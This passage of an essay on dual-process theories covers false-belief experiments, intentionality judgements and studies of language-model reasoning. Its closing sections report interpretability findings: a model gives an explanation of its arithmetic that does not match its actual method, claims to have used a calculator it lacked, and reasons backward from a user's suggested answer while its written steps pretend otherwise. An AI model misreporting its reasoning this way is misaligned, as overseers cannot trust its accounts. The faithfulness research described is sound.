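On this theory, the fast process also uses a simpler model of the mind. The slow process represents beliefs as attitudes towards claims, so it can allow for someone who believes that the morning star is above the horizon but not that the evening star is, although both are the planet Venus. The fast process records only relations between a person, an object and a place, such as Maxi, the chocolate and the first cupboard. Because Maxi has not seen the chocolate move, the record stays the same, and the observer expects him to go to the first cupboard, as she would if she had represented his belief.

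Someone who stands in a certain relation to the morning star stands in the same relation to the evening star, even if she doesn't know that both are Venus. The fast process should therefore fail whenever a person does not realise that what seem to be two things are one. This is a signature limit, a characteristic failure that results from how a process represents its subject. Because the limit comes from the process, it should appear at any age, and researchers can use it to tell which process someone is using.

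Studies of how people track what others see suggest a related limit. Adults who had to say how many dots they could see on a wall were slower and made more mistakes when a figure in the picture could see only some of the dots. They showed no such interference when the figure saw the same numeral as they did from another angle, so that a 6 looked like a 9 to him. They seem to have automatically registered what the figure could see, but not how it looked to him.

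### One robot or two

Low and Watts (2013) tested the limit with a robot that was red on one side and blue on the other. An agent who liked blue watched it from the side opposite the viewer.

| What the robot does | What the viewer sees | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| Moves from box A to box B | A red robot | A blue robot |
| Turns round inside box B | One robot with two colours | Nothing |
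| Moves back to box A | A blue robot | A red robot |

The agent has seen a blue robot go into box B and a red one come out. He should conclude that there are two robots and reach into box B for the blue one. The fast process represents only one robot, which the agent last saw going into box A, and therefore predicts that he will reach there.

Three-year-olds, four-year-olds and adults watched an agent who did not know that a robot was a different colour on each side. All three groups looked at box A, but the four-year-olds and most of the adults correctly said that he would reach into box B. When the agent was wrong only about an object's location, all three groups looked in the right place. Viewers might have looked at the wrong box in the first task because they learned about the robot's two colours too late to revise their expectations. A later study therefore showed adults both sides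 of the robot before it first moved, and they still looked at box A and said box B.

But the robot really was in box A, so a viewer who ignored the agent would also have looked there. The argument for a limited fast process depends on the other task, in which people looked where the agent wrongly thought the object was. If that result is unreliable, people may have looked at box A without tracking the agent at all.

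Suppose the eye-gaze finding is reliable, and a three-year-old looks at the first cupboard while saying that Maxi will go to the second. Does she believe that Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the first? A representationalist can say that she has stored a record that guides her eyes, but that it is not a belief because she cannot use it to answer questions. A dispositionalist would ask whether she would also be surprised to see Maxi go straight to the second cupboard. Even if she would, she is at most in between believing and not believing it, because she says the opposite.

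### A single ability from infancy

Other psychologists think that infants already understand beliefs, a position that Kaltefleiter (2022) calls the conceptual continuity view. On this account, the three-year-old can work out where Maxi will look, but she answers the question wrongly because she cannot also choose between two answers and hold back the one that fits her own knowledge. She doesn't have to do either when researchers measure her gaze.

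Defenders of this view say that infants can even attribute mistakes about identity. In one experiment, 17-month-olds watched a thief take a rattling toy while its owner was away and leave a silent one in its place. The infants looked longer when the silent toy did not resemble the original, perhaps because they expected the thief to try to fool the owner. Low and colleagues object that such a thief would be very inept. He could have taken a rattling toy from a closed box that held at least three, but he left a substitute that would reveal the theft as soon as the owner shook it.

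Low and colleagues also point out that children in some cultures control their impulses better than children in others, but do not do correspondingly better on the standard task. This is hard to explain if poor impulse control hides an ability that all children have.

Wang and Leslie, in *Is Implicit Theory of Mind the 'Real Deal'?*, defend early understanding in a different way. They found that the gaze of preschoolers and adults showed the same bias towards their own belief as spoken answers do, so the bias cannot come only from having to choose an answer. They argue that the bias is part of understanding other minds, because it is rational to start by assuming that others share your beliefs. This assumption is reasonable in ordinary life, where most people know where their things are, but it would mislead someone observing Maxi.

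### Whether the infant results hold up

Both theories try to explain infants' success, but researchers have often been unable to reproduce it. One of the most influential studies, by Southgate, Senju and Csibra in 2007, reported that two-year-olds look in advance at where a mistaken person will search. Kampis and colleagues, whose team included some of the original researchers, failed to reproduce this in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* (2021). They concluded that the procedure does not reliably get toddlers to predict actions, so it cannot show whether they understand false beliefs.

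Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) gave 66 two-year-olds four kinds of test and did not replicate the earlier results from anticipatory looking or from interaction with an adult. *Is implicit Theory of Mind real but hard to detect?* (Kulke, Wübker and Rakoczy, 2019) used more realistic scenes in two preregistered studies and also failed to replicate earlier findings. A 2018 review by Kulke and Rakoczy covered 65 published and unpublished studies, including attempts to repeat Low and Watts's work. Failures and partial successes outnumbered full successes.

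Even a successful result may not show that infants understand false beliefs, because children could pass some of the tests by tracking only whether a person knows something (Powell, Hobbs and colleagues, 2017).

The ManyBabies 2 project tested this simpler ability. It brought together researchers with opposing views, including some who had obtained the original results and some who had failed to replicate them. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports an analysis of data from 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. The full manuscript appears in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025).

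Participants watched a bear chase another animal through a forked tunnel with a box at each exit. The animal hid in one box and then moved to the other. The bear either saw this move or was away. The bear then entered the tunnel, and researchers measured how long participants looked at each exit while they waited for it to come out. The table gives the share of that time spent looking at the exit beside the hidden animal, calculated from the estimates in the manuscript.

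| | The bear knows | The bear does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 58% | 38% |
| Toddlers | 56% | 66% |

Adults clearly distinguished between the two cases. But a bear that does not know where the animal is has no reason to prefer the wrong exit, so we would expect a figure near 50 percent if adults had attributed only ignorance to it. They may have used a rule of thumb that ignorant agents make mistakes.

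The toddlers' results went in the opposite direction, which nobody had predicted. The toddlers had probably understood the chase, because they had looked towards the correct exit on simpler trials in which the bear just followed the animal. But the researchers excluded more than a third of the toddlers they tested, and the bear was away for longer when it did not know where the animal was. The researchers do not conclude that toddlers cannot tell knowledge from ignorance. *18-month-olds tailor communication to others' knowledge, new study finds* (Dolan, 2024) describes a study in which infants adjusted their pointing to what their partner knew.

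ManyBabies 2 did not test false beliefs, so it does not refute the studies that did. But if infants cannot reliably pass false-belief tests, either theory has less to explain. The older view, that children come to understand beliefs at around four, would explain the spoken answers without a second process. The adult experiments would still need an explanation, although some of them also rely on anticipatory looking.

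### Judging what someone intended

Adults also make quick judgements about other people's intentions. Suppose a farmer sprays his field and the spray drifts onto his neighbour's land, which he could have foreseen but was not his aim. In 2003 Joshua Knobe found that people tend to call such a side effect intentional if it is harmful but not if it is beneficial.

Zucchelli, Matteucci Armandi Avogli Trotti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual Process model*, tested whether cognitive load changes how intentional people judge a side effect to be. Each participant read about either harmful side effects, such as a pesticide damaging a neighbour's crop, or good ones, such as a treatment protecting it, and rated how intentional they were from 0 to 7. While doing this, some participants had to remember a complex pattern of five dots, some an easy line of four, and some nothing.

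The analysis of the first experiment included 195 people, who had no time limit. The analysis of the second included 233 others, and those under load had six seconds to answer.

| Average rating | Complex pattern | Easy pattern | No load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good side effects, first experiment | 2.06 | 2.11 | 3.30 |
| Good side effects, second experiment | 1.89 | 1.71 | 2.84 |
| Harmful side effects, second experiment | 5.46 | 5.13 | 4.97 |

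Load lowered the ratings of good side effects in both experiments but did not reliably change those of harmful ones. Zucchelli and colleagues infer that people judge harm by Type 1 processing and are more likely to deliberate about benefits. They also cite the longer time people took to judge good side effects. But under the time limit, the difference was only about half a second (3.2 seconds versus 2.7), and a slower answer need not involve deliberation.

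The researchers also assume that the logical answer is that neither kind of side effect was fully intentional. By that standard, load made people's judgements of good side effects more logical, so the result is hard to see as a simple failure of reasoning. They suggest that ratings of harm may already have been too high to rise much, but the average was about 5 on a scale that ends at 7, which leaves some room.

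The load may also have been too light. In the first experiment, people under load took about nine seconds to answer, compared with five for the others, so they may have compensated by taking more time. The dots were visual and the stories verbal, so the two tasks may not have competed for the same resources. Because each person rated each story only once, the study cannot show whether anyone revised a first impression.

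### Trusting a quick attribution

If Apperly and Butterfill are right, a quick attribution should work well when someone has not seen an object being moved, but not when she has failed to recognise something. Suppose Carla is polite on the phone to her new landlord, whom she has never met. The next morning she shouts at a man for taking her parking space, unaware that he is the landlord. A neighbour who knows the landlord might immediately think that Carla has no respect for him, because the fast process links her to the same man whether or not she recognises him. If the neighbour stops to think, she will realise that Carla does not know who he is.

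Reflection may not change other attributions. In Zucchelli and colleagues' second experiment, people with no cognitive load and no time limit still rated harmful side effects as much more intentional than good ones. An observer who thinks the farmer meant to damage his neighbour's crop could easily still think so after reflection. The observer would learn more by finding out whether the farmer would have used a safer spray if one had been available at the same price.

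## Language models on trick questions with and without written reasoning

*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) tested ten of OpenAI's language models on 150 new puzzles modelled on the three in Frederick's reflection test, which psychologists use on people. In one puzzle, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the question is how long it takes to fill half the cave. The tempting answer is 30 days, but the right answer is 59.

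The table shows how four of the models and 455 people did. "Other" covers evasive answers and mistakes that the puzzle was not designed to cause.

| | Correct | Tempting but wrong | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-curie | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |

The earliest models mostly failed to understand the puzzles (GPT-1 answered one with "a lot"). Models began to give the tempting answer only once they could follow the question, and the best of the older ones gave it more often than people did. GPT-3-curie's correct answers were probably accidental, since nearly all of them came on puzzles like the one about widgets, where a model can be right by repeating the most frequent number.

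The older models answered in a few words, but the two ChatGPT models usually wrote out some steps first. To test whether the steps mattered, Hagendorff and colleagues added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to the questions for GPT-3-davinci-003, which then wrote out steps every time. Its correct answers rose from 5 to 28 percent, and its tempting wrong answers fell from 80 to 29 percent. Other errors rose from 15 to 43 percent because the model often made mistakes in the algebra.

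The researchers also told the ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer without explaining it. ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy hardly changed, and ChatGPT-4's fell only from 95 to 88 percent. So exclusivity seems to fail for these models too, since they could usually solve the puzzles without visible deliberation.

The models may have trained on many similar puzzles. GPT-3-davinci-003 improved quickly when given solved examples before each question, from 12 to 92 percent on doubling puzzles after seven examples and from 0 to 78 percent on bat-and-ball puzzles after 30. But the answer to these doubling puzzles is always the total time minus one unit, and the answer to the bat-and-ball puzzles is always half of what is left over. The examples may have taught the model only Lucy's halving rule. We could check by asking when the cave was a quarter full. The correct answer is 58 days, but a model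 that only subtracts one would give 59.

Formulas cannot explain the whole improvement, because the ChatGPT models also did better on 50 questions that contained a false assumption, such as how many animals of each kind Moses, rather than Noah, took on the Ark. GPT-3-davinci-003 identified the false assumption 18 percent of the time, ChatGPT-3.5 74 percent and ChatGPT-4 88 percent.

### Puzzles since 2023

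Later researchers altered famous puzzles to catch models that had memorised the solutions. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) uses a riddle in which a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is three days after Friday, so the story makes sense without a trick.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants of them. The best models were almost perfect on the originals but much worse on the variants, where they often gave the original puzzle's solution. Telling them to think step by step narrowed the gap but did not eliminate it. The size of such gaps depends on how researchers choose the variants. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) used altered puzzles whose writers were told to check that large models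 still got them wrong, so failures on that set are weak evidence of how often models fail in general.

Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, have not always done better than other models on broader tests of rationality. In *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored higher than GPT-4o, but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly lower than DeepSeek-V3, which does not write a long chain.

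By 2026 some models almost never gave the tempting wrong answers on the reflection test. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) gave models written profiles of particular people and had them answer as those people would. GPT-5.6 Sol gave one tempting answer in 2,400, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave none. Claude Sonnet 5 gave tempting answers 25.5 percent of the time on one version of the test, compared with 41.1 percent for people. Turning off its reasoning eliminated most of these answers.

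If the errors came from haste, a two-system theorist would predict the opposite result. Perhaps the chain of thought let the model work out what mistake the person in the profile would make. An observer who saw only the answer "10 cents" might have concluded that the model had answered without thinking.

### What writing adds

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model passes the text so far through a fixed series of layers, each of which transforms the output of the previous layer. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

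Suppose a network has 50 layers. If it must answer the bat question immediately, it has to work out within those 50 layers that the cave was half full one day earlier. The layers may allow several steps of reasoning, but only a limited number. If it first writes "The colony doubles every day, so the cave was half full one day before day 60", it runs through the layers again for each token, and each pass can use the tokens already written. It then only has to subtract 1 from 60.

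Written reasoning makes a greater difference on harder problems. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) describes a competition question about two-digit numbers in a given base whose digits add up to the number's square root. For example, 81 is written 63 in base 13, and 6 + 3 = 9. The question asks for the smallest base with more than ten such numbers. The correct answer is 211. When the researchers made DeepSeek-R1 answer without writing reasoning, it consistently gave numbers between 15 and 25.

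*Think Fast* (2026) found a similar pattern across 16 kinds of task. The more reasoning tokens a question took, the less often models got it right without reasoning. The rank correlation was about −0.7 when the researchers counted the reasoning tokens used by OpenAI's o3-mini.

### Two-system language in machine learning

The Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, says in *Augment* (2025) that dozens of studies have used two-system theories as a guide to improving AI. Papers on reasoning models often describe a shift from System 1 to System 2, as *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) does.

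Researchers disagree about which system a language model resembles. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026), in *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, call language models "System 1 machines by design" because they learn statistical associations. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls them "quintessential System 2 machines" because they write one token at a time and typically take between half a second and five seconds. He contrasts them with programs that choose between set options in 10 to 70 milliseconds. Some of these programs interpret language but return only a choice and a probability for each option (*Nudging Decision Models*, 2026). Roitman's label depends largely on speed, and Evans and Stanovich warn against using speed to identify a type of processing.

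Abramski and colleagues tested the comparison by building networks of words. One network linked words that people associate, such as "doctor" and "sick", and others linked words through definitions and categories. The human networks were distinct enough that merging them would have lost information, but the networks from two small models were not. The human networks may have differed partly because they came from different sources. Thousands of volunteers supplied the associations, and the definitions and categories came from WordNet, a reference database, whereas each model produced all its own material.

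### Comparing the features

Predicting the next token is autonomous in Evans and Stanovich's sense, and so is every step in a chain of thought, because the same network produces all the tokens. A chain of thought is therefore close to deliberation as Frankish describes it, an organised sequence of mostly automatic steps, and unlike deliberation in theories that give it a separate mechanism.

Like human working memory, a model's written reasoning holds results for later steps, but it can run to thousands of tokens and does not fade. Someone working out a tip may forget an intermediate result of $6.40 if a friend interrupts, but a model that has written "$6.40" can read it again. Stopping a model from writing is therefore more like taking away a person's notepad than imposing a cognitive load, although a person without a notepad can still think silently for a minute before answering.

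A chain of thought can also contain suppositions. A model can write "Suppose the ball costs 10 cents", calculate that the total would be $1.20 and try another price. Evans and Stanovich would call this cognitive decoupling only if the model kept the supposition separate from what it believed, and it is disputed whether models believe anything. Models also do not always stick to what a question asks them to suppose. A model that still explains the horse's name in a version of the riddle where the cowboy leaves on Monday has answered from memory instead.

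People find deliberation tiring, whereas a model's reasoning takes up its users' time and money. According to *Exstill* (2026), raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 lifted its average on eight reasoning tests from 67.1 to 76.3 percent but used about 2.5 times as many tokens. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that higher effort often produced only small gains in accuracy.

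Models may work longest on the problems that people find hardest. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared the number of reasoning tokens models used with the time people took to choose the best explanation. The two rose together for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, even after the researchers allowed for question length. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used tasks with invented words and found such a link for o4-mini but no general one. Even a strong link would not show that people and models reason alike. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) points out that systems that work differently inside can spend effort in similar ways if each adapts to the task.

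### What starts a model reasoning

People differ most clearly from models in what makes them stop and think. De Neys suggests that a person deliberates when two intuitions are close in strength, while Evans and Stanovich point to a weak feeling that the first answer is right. In *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down* (2023), Kosinski told Reese that the models of the time could not slow themselves down. Since then, developers have trained models to start a chain of thought without being asked, and many let users choose the model's level of effort.

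*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) studied two of OpenAI's open models and found that changing the effort setting did not affect how closely their token counts tracked how hard people find the problems. A model may adjust the length of its reasoning to the problem, within the limit the user has chosen.

OpenAI's GPT-5 uses a router that sends each request to a fast model or a reasoning model, depending on the request's complexity and the tools it needs. The router avoids De Neys's circle because it classifies the question without having to compare a fast answer with a slow one. But it could easily misclassify a trick question such as the bat-and-ball problem, which is short and looks simple. A router that relied on those cues might send the problem to the fast model, just as a person who relied on them might answer too quickly.

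### Varying how much a model reasons

Yang, Gao and Wu, in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, asked 15 models exam questions in two ways, once for an immediate answer and once with written reasoning. This resembles the two-response procedure with people. For a 14-billion-parameter model called Qwen, accuracy rose from 75.2 to 78.7 percent. Reasoning corrected wrong answers on 9.1 percent of the questions and spoiled right ones on 5.5 percent, so the gain was:

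9.1 − 5.5 = 3.6 points

About 88 percent of the correct final answers had already been correct without reasoning. This is similar to the rates Bago and De Neys found in people, although the models were not answering trick questions. Reasoning lowered the smallest Qwen model's accuracy by 3.9 points because it made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct. Averaged over all 15 models, reasoning raised accuracy by 19 points in mathematics but lowered it by 3 in political science, probably because it could not make up for missing facts.

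Yang and colleagues assume that a model starts from its fast answer and then adjusts it. Their figures do not show this, because a model that worked out the answer from the beginning would produce the same numbers. Similarly, Lucy's correct answer doesn't show that she first thought of 10 cents.

Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, trained some models to prefer answers that relied on mental shortcuts and others to prefer careful answers that avoided them. They assembled 2,000 questions, each with one answer of each kind. For "Do you believe you will ace the interview?", the shortcut answer was a confident yes and the careful answer was a recommendation to prepare. Models trained on the careful answers did better at arithmetic and manipulating symbols, while those trained on the shortcuts did better on common-sense questions. When models were trained on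 a mixture of the two, accuracy changed steadily with the proportions.

That steady change resembles one of the sliders on Mugg's soundboard, but it is weak evidence for a single system because the researchers created it by mixing the training data. To stop models from preferring longer answers, the researchers had made both kinds of training answers about the same length, averaging 82 and 84 tokens. Even so, on the reasoning tests the models trained on careful answers wrote more and expressed more uncertainty than those trained on shortcuts.

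In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested 3,600 shopping agents, using six models with reasoning set to either off or high. Each agent chose one product from each of six categories in a simulated online grocery. Some saw a product already selected, a nudge that is supposed to work automatically. Others saw information about what other people chose, which is supposed to work through reflection. A control group saw neither.

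Both nudges influenced the agents. High reasoning weakened the effect of preselecting a product, as a two-system theorist would expect, but strengthened the effect of other people's choices. The weakening occurred mainly in the larger models and the strengthening mainly in the smaller ones. A simpler explanation is that a product's popularity is a reason an agent can write down and build on, while preselection is hardly a reason at all. This explanation doesn't require the agents to have two kinds of thinking.

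### When longer reasoning does not help

More reasoning may also do little to improve judgements about other minds. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on three tests of what characters think, want or feel. The hardest test, HiToM, has questions with up to four levels of belief, such as "Where does Anna think Ben thinks the chocolate is?" The table shows the accuracy of two pairs of models. The Qwen3-32B pair is the same network with reasoning switched off and on.

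| Test | DeepSeek-V3 (no long reasoning) | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiToM | 69% | 55% | 59% | 68% |
| ToMATO | 78% | 75% | 73% | 71% |
| ToMBench | 76% | 80% | 75% | 78% |

On HiToM, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 fell from 84 percent at the lowest reasoning effort to 69 percent at the highest. Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation can harm this kind of reasoning. However, they limited most outputs to 2,048 tokens, very roughly 8,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM were concentrated among responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, so many of them may have occurred because the response was cut off before it reached an answer.

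The limit could also explain why a smaller Qwen model improved from 48 to 71 percent when the researchers stopped its reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer. Asking DeepSeek-V3 to think step by step raised its accuracy on HiToM from 67 to 72 percent, so some written reasoning did help on that test.

Gong and colleagues also found that reasoning models did much better on HiToM without multiple-choice options. When given options, the models tended to look for the best fit instead of following the story through. A long chain of thought can still consist mostly of matching, much as Ruth could have judged John's hunger by matching the parts of the argument.

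### One network or two

Some engineers have tried to build the two systems as separate parts. *Exploring System 1 and 2 communication for latent reasoning in LLMs* (Coda-Forno, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests a design in which one network produces fluent text while a second reads the first network's internal state and sends back messages made of numbers instead of words. If the second network deliberates, the pair should outperform a single network given the same number of extra internal inputs.

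They trained the pair together in its strongest version and compared the average scores on five standard tests.

| Starting model | Single network with extra inputs | Two networks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 48.1% | 48.5% |
| Qwen-3 | 40.7% | 49.4% |

The pair's advantage almost disappeared for GPT-2, even though the pair had about twice as many adjustable parameters as the single network. The gap for Qwen-3 is stronger evidence of an advantage, but further training had already lowered the single Qwen-3 network's scores, so the second network may have mainly protected the pair from that decline.

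Coda-Forno and colleagues then tried problems that require several steps, such as combining 19, 36, 55 and 7 to make 65. Allowing more internal messages brought little improvement, and every system did much worse when problems included more numbers. The messages also showed little specialisation. The researchers could force them to specialise by adding a training goal, which improved some of this reasoning but made the models worse at language in general. Adding a second network evidently doesn't produce deliberation by itself. Rumana asks two-system theorists why anyone would need a second soundboard if one is flexible enough, and the question applies to these designs too.

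### Stopping early on hard puzzles

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N discs takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so three discs need 7 moves and eight need 255. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gave reasoning models this and similar puzzles at increasing sizes. The models' accuracy eventually collapsed to zero. As the puzzles became harder, they used more tokens up to a point, then fewer.

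*Not an Illusion but a Manifestation* (2025) compares this to people giving up. In 1966 Kahneman and Jackson Beatty found that people's pupils widened as they memorised more digits. According to the article, the widening peaked at about six or seven digits and then declined. The article suggests that people withdraw effort when success looks unlikely, and that models may have learned to do something similar. It presents this as a hypothesis and reports no new experiment.

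The two curves have the same shape, but it is probably a coincidence that one peaks at about seven digits and the other at seven or eight discs. Adding a seventh disc requires 64 more moves, whereas a seventh digit is only one more item to remember.

Some of the collapse came from flaws in the tests rather than from the models' effort. The same article cites a reanalysis by Lawsen, who blamed many of the failures on unsolvable puzzles and output limits. Another group repeated and refined the tasks and found that these flaws explained some of the failures, but that models still struggled with the harder puzzles.

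Another possible explanation is the length of the answer. If each move took ten tokens to write, the 4,095 moves needed for 12 discs would take 40,950 tokens. A model might describe the method and stop, using fewer tokens without having judged the puzzle too hard. Training could also shorten attempts. If developers reward only chains that end in a correct answer, a model gets almost no reward for long attempts at puzzles it almost never solves, and it may never learn to continue them.

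Two other results from *The Illusion of Thinking* do not fit well with the comparison to giving up. Models failed at similar points even when the researchers gave them the method, so finding a solution was probably not their only difficulty. They also failed on a river-crossing puzzle that needs only 11 moves, but produced much longer correct solutions to the Tower of Hanoi. If they stopped because of the work involved, we would expect the longer solutions to cause more trouble. Perhaps the Tower of Hanoi appeared more often in their training data.

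A better test would ask for only the first ten moves of a 12-disc puzzle. If the model then reasoned at length and got them right, the earlier drop in tokens probably came from the length of the answer. *Not an Illusion but a Manifestation* also suggests that rest might restore a model's performance, as it does for tired people. To test this, researchers would need to compare a model after a pause with one in a new conversation started without a pause. The network's parameters do not normally change between conversations, so there is little reason to expect the pause to help.

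## A model that adds one way and explains another way

The length of a model's reasoning reveals little about the steps that led to its answer, and the model's own explanation of those steps can be wrong even when the answer is right. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, to add 36 and 59. It answered only "95". Asked how it got this, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. Most people learn that method at school, but the model seems to have used a different one.

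### Two pathways to 95

Because the model answered immediately, it had to do the sum in a single pass through its layers. Two main pathways run in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer, combining something near 36 with something near 60 to get about 92. The other works out only the last digit, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

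The model then combines the two results. Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92. Nothing in these pathways corresponds to carrying a 1, because the estimate of size already determines the tens digit.

The rough and exact pathways both run automatically, in parallel, in the same pass, and neither corrects the other. Type 1 therefore seems a poor fit for the rough pathway, and Type 2 for the exact one. The exact pathway is exact because the model has memorised a table of one-digit sums, as many people have.

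### How the researchers traced the sum

A single neuron in a language model usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so its activity is hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for part of the network, with 30 million units called features. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 9. To find out what the arithmetic features respond to, the researchers recorded their activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They then drew a graph of how the features influenced one another as the model produced "95", leaving out the weakest influences.

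Such a graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested it by interfering with the original. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 instead of 6 to 9. If the same pattern held, suppressing the features for the final 9 would have given 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91.

Suppressing the last-digit features left the estimate of size mostly intact, which is better evidence against carrying than the answer 98. In the school method, the tens digit depends on the sum of the last digits, so disrupting that sum should also disrupt the tens digit. The answer 98 does not itself count against carrying, because someone who misread 36 as 39 and used the school method would also get 98.

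The model also uses the last-digit feature when no sum is written out. The journal *Polymer* was founded in 1960, so its volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36), and the model uses this feature to predict that year in a citation. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model evidently has a general way of adding rather than just a memorised answer to one problem.

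The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. The substitute reproduces the original model imperfectly and does not explain how the model selects which earlier words to draw on. The graph therefore misses part of the computation, which could include a carrying step, although that step would have to work alongside two pathways that already produce the answer.

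Wrong answers might help distinguish the two methods without examining the model's internals. A person who forgets to carry will get 85 for 36 + 59, but cannot make that mistake on 32 + 54, which needs no carrying. A model that relies on an estimate could be off by ten in either direction on either sum.

### Which method to attribute to the model

The model's explanation is a good justification, because carrying the 1 shows that 95 is correct, but it is probably false as a report of how the model reached 95. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training text, but learned to add through whatever internal changes improved its answers. Neither kind of learning required the explanation to match the method the model uses to add.

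The model is disposed both to add correctly and to describe the school method, but these dispositions do not settle how it reached this particular answer. Saying that someone reached a conclusion by certain reasoning is a claim about what produced the conclusion, so a dispositionalist needs evidence about the process as much as a representationalist does. Ruth's answer about John's hunger raised the same problem, since it agreed with a rule of logic that she may not have followed.

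An interpretationist could say that the model carries digits, since that description predicts its correct answers and the method it will describe if asked. But that description does not predict what happens when researchers suppress the last-digit features. Anyone who wants to explain those results should say that the model combined an estimate with a last digit, and that it can also describe the method taught in school.

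The same explanation might have been true if the model had written it before answering, because it could then have used the written 15 and the carried 1 to work out the tens digit.

### Explanations that people construct afterwards

People also give sincere explanations that cannot be right. In *Rationalization in a Reasoning Task* (1976), Evans and Wason gave people the four-card puzzle and an answer presented as correct. The answer varied between people, who readily and confidently justified whichever one they received, even if it was wrong.

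Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected many similar cases in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one, shoppers examined four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None mentioned the pair's position, and when the researchers asked whether it could have affected their choice, nearly all said no.

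The shoppers may have been right that they chose the last pair because it seemed better made, if its position made it seem that way. But in an experiment that Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published in 2005, some people gave explanations that could not have been right. The researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter secretly switched the photographs, handed over the one the person had rejected, and asked why he or she had chosen it. People detected no more than about 26 percent of the switches. Some who missed a switch explained their supposed choice by details, such as earrings, that appeared only in the photograph they had rejected, so those details could not have been why they chose the other face.

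Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often explain their behaviour from common ideas about what causes such behaviour, which is why an outsider tends to guess the same reasons. The model's mistaken account of how it adds has a similar explanation, since it was trained on plenty of text about how people add but apparently had no access to its own method.

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues compare the addition case with these experiments on switched photographs, though they warn that the evidence for the comparison is still thin. They hold that people can observe some of their own thinking, but mainly when it is slow and step-by-step. If models are similar, their explanations should be more reliable when they solve a problem by writing out the steps.

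### Testing whether a chain of thought is faithful

A chain of thought comes before the answer, so unlike the model's later explanation about carrying, it can affect the answer. But it may still omit or misdescribe the factors that produced the answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful to the extent that it reflects those factors.

Lindsey and colleagues traced three short chains of thought in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the first, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it worked from the square root of 64, as it wrote in its chain. In the second, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it could not calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation.

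In the third, the problem again required this cosine, which the model then had to multiply by 5. The user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. Since 4/5 = 0.8, the model gave 0.8 as the cosine and then multiplied it by 5 to get 4. (The cosine is about 0.76, if the angle is in radians.) The model had internally worked backward from the suggested answer to the cosine, although its written steps went from the cosine to the answer. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps changed to reach the new one. In the square-root problem, changing the suggestion did not change the final answer.

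Researchers who cannot trace a model's internal steps can add a hint instead. The usual test goes like this:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the same question again, this time with a hint towards a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours C.
3. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it.
4. The researchers check whether the chain mentions relying on the hint.

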